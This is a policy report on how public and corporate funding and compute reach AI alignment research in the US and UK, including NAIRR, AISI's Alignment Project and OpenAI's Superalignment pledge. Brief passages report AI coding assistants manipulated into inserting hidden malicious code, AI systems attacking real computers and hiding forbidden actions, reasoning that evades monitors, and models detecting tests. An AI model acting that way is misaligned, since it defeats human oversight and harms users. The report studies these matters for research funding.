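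The pilot's published totals do not separate safety from other work, so it is unknown whether fewer safety projects won awards afterwards. The whole programme grew so much that the number of safety projects could have risen while their share fell. Researchers could also have used the word "safety" less often in their abstracts while running the same experiments. Someone comparing the two periods would need to judge each project by its question and method, preferably without knowing its date.

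### From proposal to award

Researchers can apply at any time with a description of up to three pages. In January 2026 Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, described what happens next:

1. Reviewers assess proposals about once a month, with a soft deadline on the 15th. Each proposal gets at least two reviewers, and larger or more complex requests may get more.
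2. A committee matches the successful proposals to machines and services. Every organisation that supplies a resource has a representative on it.
3. The committee may change the amount or offer a different resource.
4. Applicants hear the result within three months, and gaining access to the machine takes another one to three weeks.

This is much faster than the Energy Department's INCITE programme, where a team can wait nine months. Projects can now last a year. Teams that need to test their code first can apply for a start-up award, which covers up to three months on one resource. Reviewers decide on these applications within two weeks.

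Staff from the participating sites reviewed proposals in the first call. By March 2026 the pilot was recruiting volunteer reviewers, according to a copy of its home page in Longterm Wiki's *NSF National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*. The workload helps explain this, since the pilot had been adding about 30 research projects a month over the previous year. With two reviewers each, the successful proposals alone needed at least 60 reviews a month.

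These reviewers do a narrower job than reviewers of research grants. Michael and Middelkoop compare it to "grading a math problem". Applicants have to show scientific merit, but they can do it partly by citing earlier grants or peer review of their methods. Much of the advice to applicants is about arithmetic.

One of Michael and Middelkoop's weak examples requests 18,000 node-hours on a machine with four GPUs per node, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The earlier experiments it cites add up to less than 6,000 GPU-hours, with no explanation for the difference. In a good example, one training run had taken about 500 GPU-hours on an A100, and an H100 was roughly twice as fast, so the team requested 50,000 GPU-hours for 200 runs at 250 hours each. This kind of checking can still go wrong. Another example, which they label excellent, gives the monthly cost of using an OpenAI model as $1,335, but its token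 counts and prices come to $1,375.

The format favours people who have run similar experiments before. It also brings other funders' priorities into the pilot, since a team with an NSF grant can cite that grant as evidence of merit. An alignment researcher with a new idea and no grant has about a page to make the scientific case. Researchers without an institution can't apply, because applicants need an eligible American organisation and an institutional email address. Alignment has many independent researchers, so this requirement excludes some of them before review begins.

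Approval has become much easier since the first round. Antypas (2025) reported in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* that there had been more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects by April 2025. Excluding the first round, about 315 of 450 requests were approved, or 70%, although the figures are rounded and some requests were probably still under review. At that rate, reviewers are mostly rejecting proposals that are not ready, which they seem to do better than picking the very best. A theme also matters less when most competent applicants get something.

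The programme has kept growing. The NAIRR Pilot listed more than 340 research projects and 36 classroom awards on its home page in April 2025, and more than 670 research projects and 67 classroom awards by March 2026. In September 2026, NSF reported over 800 research projects.

### Where suppliers can steer

A favourable review does not guarantee compute. In the first round, some projects that reviewers liked could not go ahead because capacity was short. According to an early version of the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a good project whose chosen machine was full would move to another if one was available. That works for an experiment that can run almost anywhere, but a team that needs several hundred linked GPUs may find no substitute.

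The matching committee gives suppliers a say at this point. This is useful because suppliers know which machines are busy and whether a project's software will run. But Dahan and colleagues give no rule for what happens if a supplier objects to a project that reviewers want. A supplier could also favour work that helps its own products, and this would not show in the reviewers' scores.

In alignment research, the conflict of interest can be direct. OpenAI and Anthropic offer access to their models through the pilot, and a researcher may want that access to test whether one of those models deceives its users. Applicants who request only government-funded resources can ask to have their applications hidden from the private partners, but those who need a company's model cannot. There is no evidence that a company has used its role in the pilot to block a critical project, but researchers who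 expect trouble might not propose one.

Overall, the pilot relies a good deal on companies. At the end of March 2025, 266 projects had resources from government agencies and 172 had resources from industry, with some using both. Antypas noted that the largest computing awards involved industry and the Energy Department. Large training experiments therefore depend most on what a company or department is willing to supply.

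Suppliers can also stop taking part. Nvidia's DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud were on pause in both September 2025 and January 2026, and neither presentation gives a reason. Microsoft's cloud remained available, as did two smaller offerings, one from Voltage Park and one from IBM and its partners. A reserved share of a government machine would be safer for a long alignment project than a contribution that a company can suspend.

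A newer route, Deep Partnerships, openly gives suppliers more influence. Each company works closely with selected projects, and the research areas, deadlines and review times vary by partnership. This is closer to mission direction than to ordinary peer review, except that a company helps to set the mission. It could suit alignment research if a company offered engineers and unusual access to a model, and if researchers could still publish results the company disliked.

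### A shared service for interpretability

The NSF National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University in Boston, is meant to let scientists examine and alter the internal workings of AI models with up to trillions of parameters. It draws on NAIRR resources and on DeltaAI, a cluster at the University of Illinois, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*.

Sharing one loaded copy of a large model makes sense because separate copies would take too many GPUs. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. An H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes about 25 GPUs, far more than the four that a typical academic can use. If 20 teams each loaded their own copy, they would need about 500 GPUs, more than the 456 that DeltaAI has.

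One shared copy running all year would use 219,000 GPU-hours. Divided among 50 teams, that is 4,380 each, less than half the maximum a newcomer can get through Britain's Gateway route. The real figure would depend on how heavily each team used the service, and popular models would need more than one copy. But interpretability experiments are often short, so many teams can plausibly take turns. Training experiments can't share a model this way, because each one permanently changes the model's parameters.

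Once a service like the fabric has its GPUs, its operators, rather than reviewers, decide which models to load and whose experiments run first. A researcher with an unusual question doesn't need a separate supercomputer award, which is a big advantage over having reviewers judge every experiment. But the operators must have loaded a suitable model, and a company that keeps its weights secret can prevent the service from offering its model.

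The fabric also favours one research agenda, because it is very useful for interpretability, somewhat useful for testing and of little use for most theory. NSF included it among its infrastructure investments in 2025 and still featured it in 2026, after safety was no longer a separate focus area. Lasting equipment may protect an agenda better than a theme does, because the organisers can rewrite a theme between calls. But if interpretability turns out to be the wrong agenda, the equipment will be harder to redirect than a few GPU-hours. NSF describes what researchers will be able to do with the fabric but gives no figures for its use or results, so we cannot yet compare it with ordinary awards.

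### Missing records of rejected proposals

The pilot publishes the projects it supports but not the ones it rejects, so outsiders can't tell whether the safety theme affected reviewers' choices. Suppose seven of the first 35 awards were for alignment. The published list would be the same whether 15 or 30 of the 150 requests had been about alignment. With 15, alignment applicants would have had a 47% success rate, against 21% for everyone else, and the theme would seem to have helped them a lot. With 30, both groups would have had a 23% success rate, and reviewers would have shown no preference.

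The theme could also have encouraged more people to apply. Detecting this would require records of requests under different themes and some evidence of what applicants had planned to do anyway.

Results are just as hard to judge. Supported teams have to file progress reports and a final report, and NSF has publicised some of the findings. For example, researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used the pilot's computers to test whether someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into adding hidden malicious code while their output looked normal, and found that this was a real danger. This is useful security research, and it is close to alignment because the manipulated model serves someone other than its user. But NSF chose the project as a highlight, so it may not be typical, and nobody knows whether the team would have found compute elsewhere.

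The 15 or so projects that passed review in 2024 without winning an award would make a better comparison group than the average rejected proposal, because reviewers had judged them good enough. NSF could find out which of them went ahead, at what scale and with what results. With 35 projects in one group and 15 in the other, only a large difference would be detectable, but the comparison would still give a rough idea of whether the compute made research possible or mainly made it cheaper.

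### The new Operations Center

In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR Operations Center, which is meant to turn the pilot into a lasting service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*). The award pays them to build a single website for requests, support users and coordinate the agencies, universities and companies that supply resources, but it does not pay for GPUs.

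The Center doesn't control allocation yet. The pilot's Allocations Working Group still manages requests and runs the review procedures, a role set out in the NAIRR Pilot's *Management and Governance*. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) gives the Center 12 months to submit a plan for taking over this work. The Center may propose new methods, keep the existing teams or combine the two. After an NSF office approves the plan, any change must take at least six months, and the whole transition should finish within two years of the award.

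San Diego and Texas also supply computers to the pilot, so the organisations that may run allocation will have an interest in how researchers use their machines. NSF has limited this conflict by not funding the Center to run the competitions that decide which resources join. The Center must also set up an independent user forum, whose members elect their own chair and board. Alignment researchers could use the forum to ask for longer projects or a reserved share, though they would compete there with much larger groups from medicine and engineering.

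The Center's priorities could shift its work away from alignment. Its deputy director, Ashley Atkins, told Bruch that it is specifically aligned with the Genesis Mission, whose list of priority areas does not include alignment. Advancing interpretability, security and trust is still one of the resource's four goals, and NSF wants the Center to measure its success against all four. But NSF mostly suggests measuring numbers of users, geographic reach, discoveries, patents, start-ups, jobs and conference papers, none of which would show whether an AI system had become safer or easier to oversee. The Center's plan for collecting data on results is due six months into the award. Adding the subject and review scores of every rejected request would take little extra work, since the pilot already handles those requests.

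## How Britain allocates compute and grants for alignment

Britain directs compute to alignment through an institution, whereas the American pilot relied on a safety theme. The government has promised part of its public AI supercomputers to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies how to make them safe. AISI decides how to use that part. It also runs the Alignment Project, a grant fund for researchers outside government. Everyone else applies for supercomputer time through routes whose subjects other people have chosen.

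### Three tracks

In July 2025 the government's *UK Compute Roadmap* set out a new way to allocate the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the group of supercomputers for which Matt Clifford had recommended programme directors. The roadmap criticised the old system for favouring "high throughput rather than high impact". An operator can keep every GPU busy with routine jobs while an important project waits in the queue. The new principles called for "Big bets over small wins", quick decisions and concentrating capacity on fewer projects.

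The roadmap has three tracks. The general-use track is for short projects from a wide range of public bodies, academics and companies. The mission-driven research track gives longer and larger awards through calls whose themes follow national priorities. The third track reserves capacity for AISI and for the Sovereign AI Unit, which has up to £500 million to support British AI companies. Each body allocates its own capacity.

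So Britain uses peer review, government themes and mission direction on the same machines, much as the US Energy Department does. The Energy Department publishes the percentage of time each route gets, but the roadmap contains no such figures, so ministers could move hours from general use to fusion research without breaking any published rule.

Most of the capacity has been at Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 GPUs and could supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year if it ran continuously. Researchers apply through a website called AIRRPortal, which launched in July 2025 and has since had about 900 projects and 2,000 users (Alam, 2026). The government and UKRI had opened five calls in about six months.

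### Applicants who review each other

The two smallest routes, Gateway and Rapid Access, accept applications at any time. Gateway is for newcomers and for testing code. Rapid Access offers small companies up to 20,000 GPU-hours over three months to develop products, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*.

The Innovator route was the next size up and closed to applications in January 2026. It offered each project 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months from a total of about 2 million, enough for 13 to 40 projects. That total was about 7% of what AIRR's two machines could supply in six months.

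UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* describes an unusual way of choosing winning proposals, which UKRI calls distributed peer review. Each applicant scores about five rival proposals, and UKRI automatically rejects the proposal of anyone who doesn't submit their reviews on time.

Applicants who review each other's proposals might mark down their competitors. To guard against this, UKRI divides applicants into pools, each with its own budget of GPU-hours, and has them score proposals from a pool other than their own. Giving those proposals bad scores can't improve an applicant's own ranking or move GPU-hours between pools.

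UKRI then sorts the proposals into three tiers. Those in the top tier get compute first, with a lottery if there isn't enough for all of them. Those in the middle tier may enter a lottery for whatever remains, and those in the bottom tier get nothing. A team from UKRI and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) makes the final decision, so civil servants help choose individual projects, which the Haldane principle may allow.

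Given the evidence on reviewers, sorting proposals into tiers makes more sense than ranking them exactly. If a single reviewer's reliability, *r*, is between 0.17 and 0.37, the average of five independent scores has a reliability of 5*r*/(1 + 4*r*), or between 0.51 and 0.75. That is good enough to separate strong proposals from weak ones, but not to decide whether the twentieth is better than the twenty-first.

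Under this method, the number of reviewers also grows with the number of applications, which helps now that AI has made proposals quick to write. A call limited to alignment projects could get about five reviews per proposal from people in the field, without relying on the small group that Alignment Journal has struggled to recruit.

In a mixed call, an alignment team has less reason to like it. Suppose one applicant in twenty works on alignment and UKRI assigns reviewers at random. The chance that none of a proposal's five reviewers works on alignment is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Outsiders might be kinder than specialists, as they were in the medical school competition, but they would have trouble telling whether an experiment on deception had already failed elsewhere, or why the result would matter. UKRI could avoid this by matching reviewers to proposals by subject, if enough alignment researchers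 applied.

### What the science calls cover

The larger awards go through calls with set subjects, so alignment's chances depend on what those subjects are.

| Route | GPU-hours per project | Subjects | Room for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | Any, mainly for newcomers and tests of code | Yes |
| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 | Early products from small companies | Only as a product |
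| Sovereign AI launch call, July 2025 | Not announced | Fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, defence and national security | Perhaps, as fundamental AI research |
| AI for Science, closed December 2025 | 200,000 to 1,000,000 | Materials, fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technology, AI-driven discovery | Only if it serves one of these |
| Innovator, closed January 2026 | 50,000 to 150,000 | AI research in general | Yes |
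| AI Open Access, 2026 | 50,000 to 1,400,000 | The same as AI for Science | Only if it serves one of these |

None of these routes lists alignment as a subject. The UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), the notice for the AI for Science call, uses the word "alignment" to mean that a project fits the priority areas.

The themes come from the UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025), which picked five fields because Britain was already strong in them, they fit wider government strategy, and AI could speed them up. Britain is arguably strong in alignment too, since it has AISI. But the strategy is about using AI to advance other sciences, and alignment is research on AI itself, so it was outside the strategy's scope rather than overlooked.

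An alignment project could still qualify under the heading of AI-driven discovery. For example, someone might study whether an AI agent that runs chemistry experiments reports its failures honestly, and the government has said it wants a framework for deploying such systems safely. In the AI Open Access call, this heading also includes "development of novel algorithms and software tools", which is very broad. But a team studying deception in general would need to rewrite its proposal, and might end up testing a narrower question than the one it cared about. This gives researchers an incentive to relabel alignment as something else, the reverse of the earlier worry that people would relabel other work as alignment.

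Applicants to both AI for Science and AI Open Access must show that they have used GPUs before and that further progress depends on having more. An interpretability team that has outgrown its own small cluster can easily show this, but a theorist who wants to run a first large experiment can't and has to start with Gateway. Reviewers also consider ambition, the credibility of the expected results and research ethics, but no criterion covers how much a project would reduce risks from AI.

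The change from Innovator to AI Open Access seems to have made things worse for alignment. Innovator invited AI research of almost any kind, though UKRI particularly wanted work that served the government's five missions, such as economic growth and the health service. According to UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, AI Open Access takes over Innovator's topics but places them under AI for scientific discovery. The new route is therefore narrower in subject, and a team with a plain alignment question has a weaker claim to an award, although the maximum award is more than nine times as large.

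People who argue for mission direction usually assume the mission will be their own. Britain has adopted much of what Clifford wanted, including large awards for the national priorities of fusion, materials and medicine. If ten science projects each win a million GPU-hours, they use about a fifth of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year, leaving less for everyone working outside those priorities. Mission direction helps alignment only where alignment is the mission, which on AIRR means AISI's share of the compute.

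Projects outside the priorities are also easier to interrupt. UKRI and DSIT can pause anyone's access to make room for high-priority work or urgent national needs, though they promise notice and help with rescheduling. A team can save a half-trained model and resume later, but a long pause in a six-month award could keep it from finishing the experiment.

### What became of the programme directors

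When the UK Government accepted Clifford's recommendation in January 2025, it promised plans for allocation but did not promise to appoint directors. The roadmap set out those plans six months later, using tracks, themes and calls, but it did not include directors either.

In January 2026 the UK Government reported that it had met its commitments on 38 of the plan's 50 actions. Its account of compute covered the launch of Isambard-AI, up to £250 million for cloud capacity and a sixfold expansion at Cambridge. It did not mention directors, and there seems to have been no announcement of an appointment, so ministers apparently dropped the role after accepting its aim.

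This matters because a theme is a much weaker form of direction than a person. In the AI for Science call, researchers had a month to apply, and independent experts in AI, science and supercomputing judged the applications. Nobody was responsible for identifying missing experiments and asking teams to run them, or for moving compute hours from failing projects to better ones. The government directed the research when it wrote the list of subjects, and after that the process was ordinary peer review.

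The Sovereign AI Unit comes closest to what Clifford described. According to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), the unit's first call opened on 30 June 2025 and closed on 7 July. Applicants answered 17 questions, and a panel of AI researchers was to judge the answers rapidly. The government later reported in a press release that the resulting pilot supported biosciences, advanced materials and foundational AI research, and included some of the largest training runs academics had ever carried out on British machines. Some of the foundational research might be relevant to alignment, but the government has not described it that way.

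In April 2026 the Unit gave six start-ups access to the supercomputers, and the UK government compared the Unit's approach to a venture capital firm's. Underside's *UK Sovereign AI Fund* (2026) puts the total at over 3 million GPU-hours, or at least 500,000 per company on average, which is 50 times the largest Gateway award. Sovereign AI says this route is for a small number of strategically significant companies. Britain therefore has a body that can make large, fast, discretionary awards of compute, but its purpose is to build up British industry.

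### The capacity reserved for AISI

The government promised AISI "dedicated" compute but seems never to have said how much. The trade association techUK noticed this when the roadmap came out and asked for more detail on the new allocation model, including AISI's part in it.

Each 1% of Isambard-AI provides about 480,000 GPU-hours a year, equivalent to 54 GPUs running continuously. With 1%, AISI would have less compute than a single large science project. With 10%, it would have about 4.8 million GPU-hours a year, which could support a serious programme of training experiments. Unless AISI's share is published, nobody outside government can tell whether the promised compute makes up for alignment's absence from the science calls.

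AISI will also use the hours for work other than alignment. According to the roadmap, this includes testing foundation models, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and analysing the risks of the most advanced AI. If a company releases a new model that may help people build weapons, AISI has to test it within weeks, while a study of how models acquire aims can wait. Urgent work will therefore tend to get the hours first, and AISI doesn't appear to publish how it divides them.

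There is still a good case for the arrangement. AISI handles sensitive material, such as methods for defeating a model's safeguards, and could hardly describe it in a proposal for rival applicants to score. It can also start an experiment without waiting for a call for proposals. Reserved capacity should also last longer than a theme. But the arrangement is only a policy that Parliament has not written into law, and the prime minister whose government promised it has since left office.

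Researchers outside AISI can use the reserved capacity mainly through collaboration. The roadmap describes no open competition for it. UK AISI's *Grants* page lists a Challenge Fund that offers £50,000 to £200,000 for work on AI safety and security, and compute may be available case by case. The Alignment Project was a better option for outsiders who wanted both money and compute for alignment.

### How the Alignment Project chooses

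AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. The project's backers included the Canadian government's AI safety institute, Anthropic, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, UKRI and ARIA. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the project offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and investment from private funders for commercial ideas.

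The selection process borrows from both mission direction and peer review. UK AISI first sets the agenda in *Our priority research areas*, which asks how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they may attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. The first question belongs to AI control, and the second to alignment in the narrower sense. Within these limits, researchers propose their own projects, and AISI encourages applications from people who have never worked on the subject.

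Applicants first send an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the expected results and timetable, and 200 on the budget. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (whether the work will produce something others can use) and the team's ability to deliver.

Each shortlisted team then works with a research sponsor for four weeks to improve its proposal. The sponsor can help fix a flaw, whereas ordinary peer reviewers either reject the proposal because of it or approve the proposal with the flaw still there. This is especially valuable for newcomers, because an economist may have an excellent idea about incentives but not know which version of it would help an AI developer.

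AISI has a panel independent of the sponsors judge the final proposals, because a sponsor who has spent four weeks on a proposal will probably want it to win. The panel can correct for a sponsor's enthusiasm, but only partly for a sponsor's taste. If the sponsors all favour the same kind of project, the proposals will have shifted toward it before the panel reads them.

Each funder in the coalition may also review and score applications by its own criteria, and the final decisions draw on all of these reviews. This could provide some of the independence that makes several decision-makers safer than one, because a funder may like a project that the panel finds odd. But applicants can't see those criteria. A company might prefer work that improves its products, or a charity might favour a particular research agenda, and the guidance doesn't require either to explain its scores.

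AISI keeps some control after the award. It pays grants monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its milestones, and the sponsor may take part in review meetings. It can therefore notice a failing project much sooner than a funder that waits for a final report. However, the guidance doesn't describe go/no-go decisions like ARIA's. Payment in arrears is also hard on a small non-profit that has to cover salaries first, although AISI may make one advance payment in exceptional cases.

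### The first round

| Stage | Planned date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions of interest | 30 July to 10 September 2025 | Over 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries |
| Shortlist | 17 September | 101 proposals |
| Full applications | 15 October | Reviewers and a moderation board assess them |
| Decisions | 5 to 19 November | 60 awards, announced in February 2026 |

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that about one applicant in eight reached the shortlist, and about six in ten of those won a grant. AISI therefore rejected most applicants at the first stage, based on short forms, before sponsors had helped any of them.

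AISI had also planned to make this first cut in a week. If each form took one person twenty minutes to read, 800 would take about 267 hours, or nearly seven people working full time for that week. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that such a cut is partly arbitrary even when reviewers have complete papers. The careful review, which involved sponsors and a separate panel, covered only the 101 teams that got through.

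Under the planned timetable, applicants would have received decisions eight to ten weeks after the first deadline. AISI announced the awards about three months after the planned decision date, during an AI summit in India. It may have told the winners earlier, so the delay in starting work could have been shorter.

The winning projects vary widely. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* lists two more projects. Benjamin Van Roy is working on a mathematical model of how training could produce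 a dangerous system, and John Duchi is leading a project on the data that AI agents need to learn people's honest preferences.

A call for GPU-hours alone would probably have attracted few of the economists. But the list doesn't show how much of this work is new, because some of the winners may have been planning it anyway.

### The money and the cloud credits

The total awarded in the first round is unknown because sources disagree about whether £27 million was available or awarded. When AISI announced the 60 awards, it said that new partners had brought the total funding available to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* also reported the sum as available. In August 2026, however, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* page described over £27 million as already awarded in the first round. The announcement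 is the better guide because it was made at the time. If all £27 million had gone to the 60 projects, the average grant would have been £450,000, which is plausible for grants of £50,000 to £1 million but doesn't prove that all the money was awarded.

The cloud credits are small by AIRR's standards. At an assumed £3 per GPU-hour, £5 million buys about 1.7 million GPU-hours, and a single science project can request 1.4 million on Isambard-AI. Shared equally among 60 projects, the credits would give each about 28,000 GPU-hours, enough to run three GPUs for a year. Theorists will use little of this, leaving more for the others. If only 20 projects needed compute, each could run about nine GPUs for a year, which is comfortable for interpretability work on a mid-sized model but very little for repeatedly training a large one.

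The British government leads the Alignment Project and owns Isambard-AI, but the project depends on Amazon for cloud computing. One likely reason is that AIRR projects have to take place in Britain, while the Alignment Project has winners in eight countries. Cloud credits also let a team choose when to start. British winners could use both Isambard-AI and the credits, and AISI could in principle lend them some of its reserved capacity, but the published guidance doesn't offer this.

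### Criticism and early results

The Alignment Project has attracted little public criticism. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short Effective Altruism Forum post from the time of the launch, said £15 million "doesn't seem huge" and called the research agenda "surprisingly theoretical", citing information theory, game theory and cognitive science as examples.

The point about size is fair, even after the increase to £27 million. The point about theory is more a matter of judgement. Theory costs little, AI companies have less commercial reason to fund it, and two of the project's advisers support it. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, told UK AISI that a solution has to survive "optimization pressure", meaning a capable system's search for ways around it, and that provable guarantees suit this problem. Someone who expects dangerous systems within three years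 might still prefer more work on current models.

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist when the project began, has since given a broader reason for funding outsiders. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), written as he prepared to leave, he says he once thought most of the safety research he wanted belonged inside AI companies, a view he now calls "a bad take". Some experiments do need a company's scale or full access to its best models, but he thinks companies' safety teams have settled, partly through groupthink, on a fairly narrow set of strategies that may not be enough. He plans to start a non-profit to pursue several different approaches, none of which he considers very likely to work. If he is right about the companies, public money and compute should mostly go to work they are not doing, which is a reason to welcome the odd mixture of projects AISI chose.

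Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, and LawZero, which he founded, won a grant. There is no sign that he took part in that decision, but the guidance has no rule for advisers with an interest in an application. OpenAI is contributing about a fifth of the total funding. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, OpenAI said that its money would not influence which projects were chosen. It joined only as the first awards were announced, so it probably had little chance to influence them. In a later round, its assurance would be harder to check, because the rules let funders score applications by their own criteria.

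None of the projects seems to have published results from the grant yet. They can't have started much before the end of 2025, and most research takes more than a year to appear. The 41 shortlisted teams that didn't get a grant would make a useful comparison group, because they also had four weeks with a sponsor. AISI could find out which of them did the work anyway, but it has not announced any plan to do so.

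### The missing second round

In February 2026 AISI said applications for another round would open that summer. By August, according to the project's website, AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run other academic grant programmes. The website gave no reason.

More than 700 applicants had received nothing, and some had presumably kept working on their ideas so they could apply again. The Swedish study of targeted grants found that unsuccessful applicants moved towards a funder's topics as much as the winners did. If that happened here, the Alignment Project may have drawn several hundred people closer to alignment with no expense beyond reviewing their applications. They are unlikely to stay without money or compute, and they will be slower to respond to the next call.

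The cancellation also left a gap in the supply of compute. A British university team might want 100,000 GPU-hours to study how deception develops during training. Gateway gives a tenth of that. Innovator was the right size but has closed. AI Open Access is large enough, but the team would have to present its work as a contribution to scientific discovery. AISI takes no open applications for its reserved hours. Renting the GPUs at £3 an hour would cost £300,000, more than the Challenge Fund's maximum grant.

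## Whether those in charge keep to the mission

A team that spends a year preparing a large experiment needs a funder that will still want the result at the end. ARIA and AISI have no customers or shareholders to satisfy, yet ARIA cancelled an £18 million grant and AISI postponed the second round of the Alignment Project. The best-known promise of compute for alignment came from an AI company, which has both customers and shareholders.

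### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, led it with Jan Leike, and they aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" for the work over that period in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023).

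OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would shrink as a share of the total whenever the company bought more chips. Many people wrongly took the pledge to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI had. OpenAI also didn't say whether the 20% was a yearly amount or a total for the four years. And although it called the new team its chief research bet, it expected "many teams to contribute", so other teams might have a claim on the compute too.

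Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team itself never learned which reading was right. The difference is large. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year after the pledge, for example, alignment's share of the total would be as follows.

| Reading of the pledge | First year | Fourth year | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, as it grows | 20% | 20% | 20% |
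| A fifth of the 2023 amount, every year | 20% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| A twentieth of the 2023 amount, every year | 5% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1% of the 2023 amount for three years, then 17% | 1% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

The first row doesn't fit the wording of OpenAI's promise. Under the other three, OpenAI could have kept the promise with 1.3% to 5.3% of its compute over the period.

About half a dozen people told Kahn that the team never got anything close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. Under the last reading in the table, even 1–2% could have been on schedule in the first year, so the pledge was nearly impossible to break until its term was almost over.

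In practice, the team got its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. The team could ask for extra GPUs between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused, and some of its more ambitious ideas stalled. Five of Kahn's sources said the problem worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever, then on the board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. Sutskever had apparently been the only member with enough influence to win compute for the team, though a reserved share is supposed to make such influence unnecessary.

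Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. But Leike, who resigned in May 2024, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and, as Goldman (2024) noted, folded it into its broader research. Fortune (2024) reported that by August several more safety researchers had left, including another co-founder, John Schulman.

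Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied, thanking Leike and promising to keep improving safety work. They emphasized testing models under development much more than theory for far more powerful ones. That is a reasonable view of the research, and OpenAI could have announced it as a change of strategy before the team ran short of compute.

In the summer of 2024, after US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, Altman restated it as a commitment of at least 20% of computing resources to safety work across the whole company. The new wording dropped the link to superintelligence, so safety tests of a new chatbot could count towards the total. Altman gave no breakdown, though OpenAI can evidently produce one, since in 2026 it reported how its GPU allocations had shifted within a week.

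Companies don't always give in to commercial pressure. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). This presumably costs Anthropic sales. But the company can end the pause whenever it likes, and a pause less than a week old is little evidence of what Anthropic will do if its rivals keep releasing new models.

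### A change made for research reasons

Three days later Anthropic announced a different kind of change. Its interpretability team had spent years trying to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into parts people can understand. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

One reason is that a complete explanation has proved difficult. Another is that developers need help now. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read their written reasoning catch less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than a predecessor's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions their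 developers had forbidden. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did these things, and interpretability is a natural way to study that.

The team's newer methods, which translate a model's internal activity into text, are already the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its products. Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Outsiders can check several of these reasons, for example by testing whether written reasoning is becoming less informative. That makes the change much easier to defend than OpenAI's. But better monitors also help Anthropic sell its models, so research and business reasons favour the same decision, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each mattered.

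The larger worry is that other directors are making the same choice. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said that Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 knew it was being tested was one influence on his thinking. So two of the strongest teams in the field are not choosing independently. Because each has access to the newest models, each may be right that near-term work is its best contribution, but the field could still end up with too little longer-term work.

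Someone else would have to pay for that. *Reverse engineering*, a page in an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full-time on taking networks apart in this way. It names Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, among them, so fewer work independently of the big companies. Supporting 50 independent researchers at an assumed £150,000 a year each would cost £7.5 million a year. The Alignment Project's £27 million would cover that for less than four years if it paid for nothing else.

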